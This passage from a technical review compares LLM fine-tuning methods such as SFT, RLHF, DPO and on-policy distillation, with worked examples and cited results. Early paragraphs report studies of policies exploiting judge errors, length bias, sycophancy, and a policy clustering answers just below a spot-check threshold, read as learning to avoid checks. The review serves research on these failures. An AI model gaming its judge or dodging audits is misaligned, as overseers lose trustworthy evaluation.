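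Better judges address the cause of this overfitting, and their accuracy matters most when ranking the best answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) simulated judges that ranked either the best or the worst answers in reverse order. When the judge misranked the best answers, the policy looked acceptable at first, but its win rate collapsed as it moved further from its starting point. A judge that ranked good answers correctly was enough to guide training, even if it misranked bad ones.

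Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference datasets so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones, with mixed results. On the Stack Exchange questions, PPO then produced answers shorter than the SFT model's, and these beat the answers from ordinary PPO 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On the conversations, the reward model's scores were still strongly biased towards longer answers.

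For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop optimisation from making agreement more common. They proved that this changes the policy as little as possible, but did not train a model with it. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which the policy might learn to fool. It also only keeps sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level, which may already be high after SFT.

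A developer who can't use a better judge on every answer can still use one on some of them. Wang and colleagues replaced the ordinary judge's score with the better judge's "gold" score on a random sample of answers, and penalised the policy when the ordinary score had been much too high. Checking 20 per cent of answers with small penalties gave a win rate about four points higher than checking 2 per cent with penalties ten times as large. Checks aimed at suspicious answers were no more effective than random ones. They also produced a small cluster of answers just below the threshold for a check, an early sign that the policy was learning to avoid being checked.

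## Which part of preference optimisation makes the difference

Preference optimisation differs from SFT in several ways at once. The model trains on answers it wrote itself, a judge decides which of them are better, and training makes the worse ones less likely instead of ignoring them. RLHF also uses the labels to train a reward model, which then scores the policy's answers. Some methods have only one or two of these features, and comparing them helps show where the benefit comes from.

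### Training on the model's own text

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores each token of the text a student model generates. Several 2026 training recipes use it as their final stage. The update makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the training signal is $\ln(0.1/0.6)=-1.79$.

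The method involves no preferences and changes only the contexts in which the student learns. If the teacher gives answers A, B and C 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, as the demonstrators did in the running example, a student that learns perfectly will give them at the same rates, including the answer with the invented fact.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) tested that change in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, using T5 models with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. In ordinary distillation, a student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on a fixed set of texts rather than on texts it generates itself. Averaged over the student sizes, on-policy students improved 2.1 times as much as ordinary ones in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. In summarisation, on-policy training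 on 5 per cent of the news articles, without any human summaries, beat ordinary distillation on the full dataset with human summaries.

The team also varied the direction of the KL divergence. The best direction depended on the task, but training on the student's own text helped on every task. This suggests that the source of the text matters more consistently than whether the KL divergence is forward or reverse.

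*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, cites the Qwen3 developers' figures comparing on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from a model already fine-tuned on a teacher model's answers.

| Training | Competition mathematics (%) | Science questions (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
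| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation needs a teacher that is already good, and training that teacher adds to the cost. In a cleaner comparison, Thinking Machines trained a base model with reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the original base model. The student matched the teacher in fewer than 10 update steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, whereas distillation gives feedback on every token. But distillation could transfer the successful strategy only after reinforcement learning had found it.

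Training a model on its own text is not enough without something to grade that text. Thinking Machines sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and used ordinary SFT to train the same model on them. On average this should change nothing, because the data match the model exactly. Yet the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. They suggest this happened because the mix of answers in each batch differs slightly from the model's own probabilities. Ten answers might contain A six times, B three times and C once, and SFT then moves the model towards those proportions. After that, the remaining data no longer match the model. In on-policy distillation, the teacher stays fixed, so training pulls the student back towards it.

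The teacher may not give a low grade to a wrong answer that follows predictably from the text before it. In one example, the student was asked how many ice cubes were left in a hot frying pan and treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong approach but not to the wrong final answer. Song and Zheng (2026) warn in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that even a capable teacher can mislead a student after the student has made an error.

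The student must also be able to use the teacher's guidance. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the method works when the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover. On-policy distillation can transfer habits as well as abilities. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), which describes new training software, a student adopted its teacher's shorter reasoning without any reward for brevity.

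### A model as its own teacher

A developer with demonstrations but no stronger model can still use this approach. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the prompt, a demonstration and an instruction to write its own answer, while the student receives only the prompt. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) applies the same idea to problems with a reference solution.

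On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 per cent of cases without a demonstration and all of them with one. With the demonstration, it was also closer to the original model than an SFT model was (KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26).

The team then taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. After SFT, it got every detail right on 80 per cent of direct questions and also scored 80 per cent on indirect ones, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid. With self-distillation, the scores were 89 and 98 per cent. In another test, they trained a reasoning model on medical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT cut its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent and made its answers shorter, while self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent.

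Self-distillation changes the target as well as the training text, because the student imitates the model's version of a demonstration instead of the demonstration itself. To separate the effects of these two changes, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a student offline on answers that the same teacher had written. This student did better than one trained with SFT on the original demonstrations but worse than the on-policy version, so both changes seem to have helped.

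The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as much time. It also depends on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. It worked poorly for turning a model that didn't reason into one that did, since that requires answers far from what the model already writes.

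### Selecting answers, then imitating them

A developer can also add a judge without changing the SFT loss. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks the best one, and SFT trains the model on the chosen answers. This is often called rejection sampling, or best-of-$n$ imitation.

Suppose the perfect SFT model in the running example writes four answers, and a judge always ranks A over B and B over C. The winner is A unless none of the four answers is A, which has probability $0.5^4=0.0625$. It is C only if all four are C, which has probability $0.2^4=0.0016$. The new demonstrations are therefore 93.75 per cent A, 6.09 per cent B and 0.16 per cent C.

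Perfect SFT on these demonstrations reproduces those proportions, which are close to the 92.4, 7.5 and 0.1 per cent that ideal RLHF gives at $\beta=0.5$. The average reward is also nearly the same, at 1.93 for SFT and 1.92 for RLHF. So SFT on selected answers is a form of preference optimisation, with the preference in the data instead of the loss. It is also vulnerable to the same errors by the judge. If the judge mistakenly puts the padded answer first, best of four raises B's share from 30 to 76 per cent.

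Unlike RLHF, selection uses only the ranking of the answers. If the judge scored A at 2 and B at 1.99, RLHF at $\beta=0.5$ would keep both, at about 63 and 37 per cent, but best of four would still nearly eliminate B. Selection is therefore less sensitive to the size of the judge's scores, but it can discard a good alternative over a trivial difference.

Jiang and colleagues cite work by Qin and Springenberg that makes the connection to reinforcement learning precise. Suppose each answer earns a reward of 0 or 1, and the answers come from a starting policy $\pi_0$. Since $u\ge 1+\ln u$ for any positive number $u$,

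$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,r(y)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[r(y)\left(1+\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)\right].$$

The left side is the expected reward, which reinforcement learning maximises. On the right side, training can change only the average of $r\ln\pi_\theta$, which is the SFT objective on the answers that earned a reward. Imitating successful answers therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact when the policy equals $\pi_0$ and can loosen as the policy moves away, which is a reason to sample new answers after a while.

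### Reweighting the SFT loss

Another group of methods keeps the demonstrations and changes how much each token counts. Jiang and colleagues show that the SFT gradient equals a policy gradient in which an answer that matches the demonstration has a reward of $1/\pi_\theta$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability of giving that answer, and any other answer has a reward of zero. A matching answer that the model gives 1 per cent of the time thus has a reward of 100, and one that it gives half the time has a reward of 2.

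*On the Generalization of SFT* treats this as a flaw and removes it. Its method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability $p$. SFT raises the score of a demonstrated token in proportion to $1-p$, and DFT in proportion to $p(1-p)$. DFT therefore halves the push on a token with probability 0.5 and cuts it to a hundredth at 0.01, so very unlikely tokens have little effect on training.

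The running example shows what this does to the target. If A, B and C are single tokens, DFT maximises the average probability of the demonstrations instead of their average log-probability. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the policy's three probabilities, that average is

$$0.5\,a+0.3\,b+0.2\,c,$$

which is highest when the policy always gives A. DFT would thus eliminate the invented fact without any judge, but only because fewer demonstrators gave it. In the earlier case of ten accurate wordings at 8 per cent each and one false claim at 20 per cent, DFT would settle on the false claim. It favours common answers, much as a low temperature does.

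In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, DFT caused less forgetting than SFT but more than self-distillation. In *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that DFT still treats every demonstration as equally reliable. They reduce the weight of whole demonstrations to which the model assigns unusually low probability. A demonstration one standard deviation worse than the batch average gets a weight of 0.37. They report better results on mathematics than SFT and DFT, but the method will also reduce the weight of a correct demonstration of something new.

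A model that scores higher straight after SFT can score lower once reinforcement learning follows. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared many SFT losses on logic puzzles, then applied the same reinforcement learning to every model. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the loss that gave the best score before reinforcement learning gave the worst score after it. That loss trained only on tokens to which the model already gave a fairly high probability.

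The paper's own method, PEAR, gives a token less weight when the model would be unlikely to continue from it as the demonstration does. If the source of the data would continue that way 72 per cent of the time and the model only 2 per cent, the weight is about 0.03. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 38.3 per cent of the puzzles if it had first been trained with PEAR, and 13.1 per cent if it had been trained with standard SFT. Both methods used the same demonstrations, so how well the demonstrations fit the model's own behaviour seems to affect how much reinforcement learning can add.

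### Rewards made from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also supply a reward. In *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025), the model being trained writes eight answers to each prompt. A second model converts each answer and the human one to vectors that represent their meaning, and the reward is their similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The model being trained can therefore earn a high reward with wording that no demonstrator used.

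This handles the ten accurate wordings better than DFT does. If any two accurate answers have a similarity of 0.9, and an accurate and a false answer have a similarity of 0.5, then an accurate answer scores 0.83 on average over the demonstrations and the false claim scores 0.60. But "dismissed forty workers" and "hired forty workers" share a subject and most of their words, so a similarity measure could easily rate them as nearly equivalent.

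With one of the two datasets, Qwen2.5-7B won 26.3 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons after similarity training, 21.0 per cent after SFT and 30.7 per cent after both in sequence. Results on tests with fixed answers were mixed. With the other dataset, SFT lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 25.0 to 20.0 per cent, while similarity training lowered it only to 24.3. In programming, SFT raised the score from 56.7 to 65.2, and similarity training left it unchanged. Similarity training may have affected these scores less simply because it changed the model less, since the SFT run used ten times the learning rate.

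Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which the demonstrations would be good choices. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* trains such a reward model alongside the policy during the SFT stage and reports that this helps.

A simpler method, SPIN, treats each demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one, but this comparison may add less than it seems to. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that a version of SPIN with a linear loss has exactly the same expected gradient as SFT. Lowering the probability of all the model's own answers equally has no effect on average, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. The usual SPIN loss is not linear, so the proof doesn't cover it. Still, the proof shows that labelling the model's own answers "rejected" isn't enough, and that the training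 signal has to distinguish between them.

### What rejected answers add

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared training methods on small illustrative problems and full-scale language models in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Methods that sampled from the current model, or that lowered the probability of some answers, generally beat those that only imitated good answers from a fixed dataset.

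When the model generates the answers and the reward is pass or fail, the push away from bad answers adds nothing to the expected gradient. The identity behind the SPIN result also gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{right}}\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong}}\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Rewarding only right answers (the left side) produces the same update on average as penalising only wrong ones (the right side). In the running example, if A and B pass and C fails, both methods raise A's score by 0.10 and B's by 0.06, and lower C's by 0.16.

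A real batch contains only a few of the possible answers, so rewarding correct solutions and penalising wrong ones have different effects. Rewarding a sampled solution takes probability from every other solution, including correct ones the model didn't sample. Penalising a wrong solution spreads its probability over the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and colleagues in which training only with penalties for wrong answers often matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

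Penalties work only if the model already gives some probability to a good alternative. If the right token has a probability near zero, it gains almost nothing when another token loses probability. Song and Zheng describe distillation methods that address this by adding the teacher's preferred tokens when they penalise the student's choice.

Rejected answers matter more when another model wrote the data, because the updates then no longer balance out. When DPO compares two such answers, much of what they share cancels out, so the model learns mainly from the difference between them. This would explain why training on Geng and colleagues' weak answers harmed Llama models under SFT but not under DPO. In the RL's Razor experiments, though, training on the model's own correct answers alone was enough to prevent forgetting.

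### Fresh answers or a fixed dataset

Online preference training labels new answers from the current policy, while offline training uses a fixed set of pairs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that the DPO loss doesn't depend on how the answers were generated. Researchers can therefore compare online and offline training fairly by changing the data and keeping the rest of the method the same.

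The advantage of online training is easiest to explain when each new answer gets a new, accurate label. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on a model that predicts protein structures, where every attempt can be scored exactly. With 100 scored attempts, the two methods did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average score of 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 regardless of how many attempts were scored. Extra scores helped much more when they were for the improved model's attempts than when they were for the original model's.

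Language models usually have no such exact score, and an online judge can do harm if its errors are easy to exploit. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline and held there, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. According to the paper, the online policy kept adapting to the reward model's biases, whereas offline training used the reward model only once, to label a fixed dataset.

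### Why a detour through a reward model is puzzling

In RLHF, the online judge is usually a reward model trained on the same human labels that DPO would use. Swamy and colleagues point out that this should give RLHF no advantage over DPO. The reward model can at best preserve the information its training labels contain about people's preferences, and sampling more answers from the policy adds no new human judgements.

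They also proved that RLHF and direct training on the preference pairs produce the same policy under idealised conditions. The main condition is that each reward function the reward model can represent corresponds to a policy the trained model can represent, and vice versa. Training must also find the exact optimum. The result then holds for any number of preference pairs, however poorly they cover the possible answers.

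The argument is short if we set $\beta$ to 1 and replace the penalty for leaving the reference model with a bonus for entropy, $H(\pi)$. Direct training searches for the policy whose log-probabilities, used as rewards, best predict the labels. Call that policy $\hat\pi$. The reward model searches an equivalent set with the same loss, so it arrives at $\ln\hat\pi$ as its reward. Reinforcement learning then maximises

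$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\ln\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big]+H(\pi)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

which is highest when $\pi=\hat\pi$. It therefore ends at the policy that direct training had already found. A second theorem extends this to DPO and a reference model, on the further assumption that the network can represent the policy that would be best if there were no limits on what it could express.

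To test whether this holds in practice, the team trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT model and used the same preference data, and all policy training used DPO. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the preference pair.

Online DPO clearly won with GPT-4o as the judge. Its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when the team varied the amount of preference data. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human labels. This gain also appeared when the team measured the training objective directly, so it wasn't only an artifact of GPT-4o's judgments.

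### Explanations that fell short

The experimental result doesn't match the theorem, so one of the theorem's assumptions must fail in a way that affects the result. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. One, which they attribute to Xu and colleagues and to Song and colleagues (both 2024), is that offline methods don't keep the policy close enough to the reference model when the pairs cover too few of the possible answers. This probably contributes, but adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close the gap in earlier work, and the new experiment used the same form of regularisation for both versions.

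Xu and colleagues also argued that online training faces an easier optimisation problem, but they had compared DPO with PPO, a different algorithm. When online and offline training both use DPO, the remaining possibility is that extra samples help the optimiser even if they carry no new information. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, and the win rate barely changed.

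Reward models may make better use of varied data. To test this, the team collected pairs from the SFT model alone, labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO starting from the SFT model now did only about as well as offline DPO, which is unsurprising because it was relabelling the same kind of summaries. But online DPO starting from the offline DPO model still improved that model.

The most informative test compared three ways of expressing a reward. An ordinary reward model gives one score to a whole answer, the second method sums the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and DPO's implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities. On held-out preference pairs, the ordinary reward model was the most accurate, the plain sum was second, and DPO's reward was the least accurate. They ranked in the same order when each was used to choose the best of many new summaries. The reward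 model therefore learned the preferences better than the policy did, although the two had nearly the same network and were trained on the same data.

### Judging as the easier task

Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a gap between generation and verification, meaning that for many tasks a rule that recognises a good answer is simpler than a rule that produces one. In their maze example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs the right direction at every square. Preference pairs from a few routes might be enough to teach a model to judge routes but not to produce them.

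On this account, the reward model and policy can express the same things in principle, but training needs less data to find simple functions. The reward model learns a simple judge, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple judges, while DPO has to search all policies. DPO's formula converts between a reward and its ideal policy, but that doesn't make the two equally easy to learn. The team proved that RLHF is equivalent to direct training restricted to the smaller set of policies, provided that the network can represent the solutions. They know of no practical way to impose the restriction except by training a reward model first.

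Two experiments tested the prediction that the advantage disappears when judging is no easier than writing. In the first, the models wrote summaries of only two words, which took almost no planning. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most. In the second, the reward was the overlap between a summary and the human-written one. Computing that overlap requires the human summary, and anyone who has it can copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement in this experiment.

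Both results fit the theory, but they also have simpler explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to do better. In the overlap test, the reward model may simply have scored summaries poorly, because it can't predict the exact wording of a human summary from a new post. Poor scoring would make online training useless under any theory. In support of the theory, the researchers found that reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at choosing summaries as larger ones. That suggests the reward models had learned something simple, but not that their scores were accurate, since Singhal and colleagues' reward models had also learned something simple, namely length.

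The evidence comes from one kind of task, summarising Reddit posts, and one family of small models. The theory predicts that the advantage of online training should vanish with unlimited preference data, but it didn't shrink over the range of data Swamy and colleagues could test. The theory also predicts a larger advantage on tasks that need long plans, such as extended conversations or work with software tools. They leave that prediction to future experiments.
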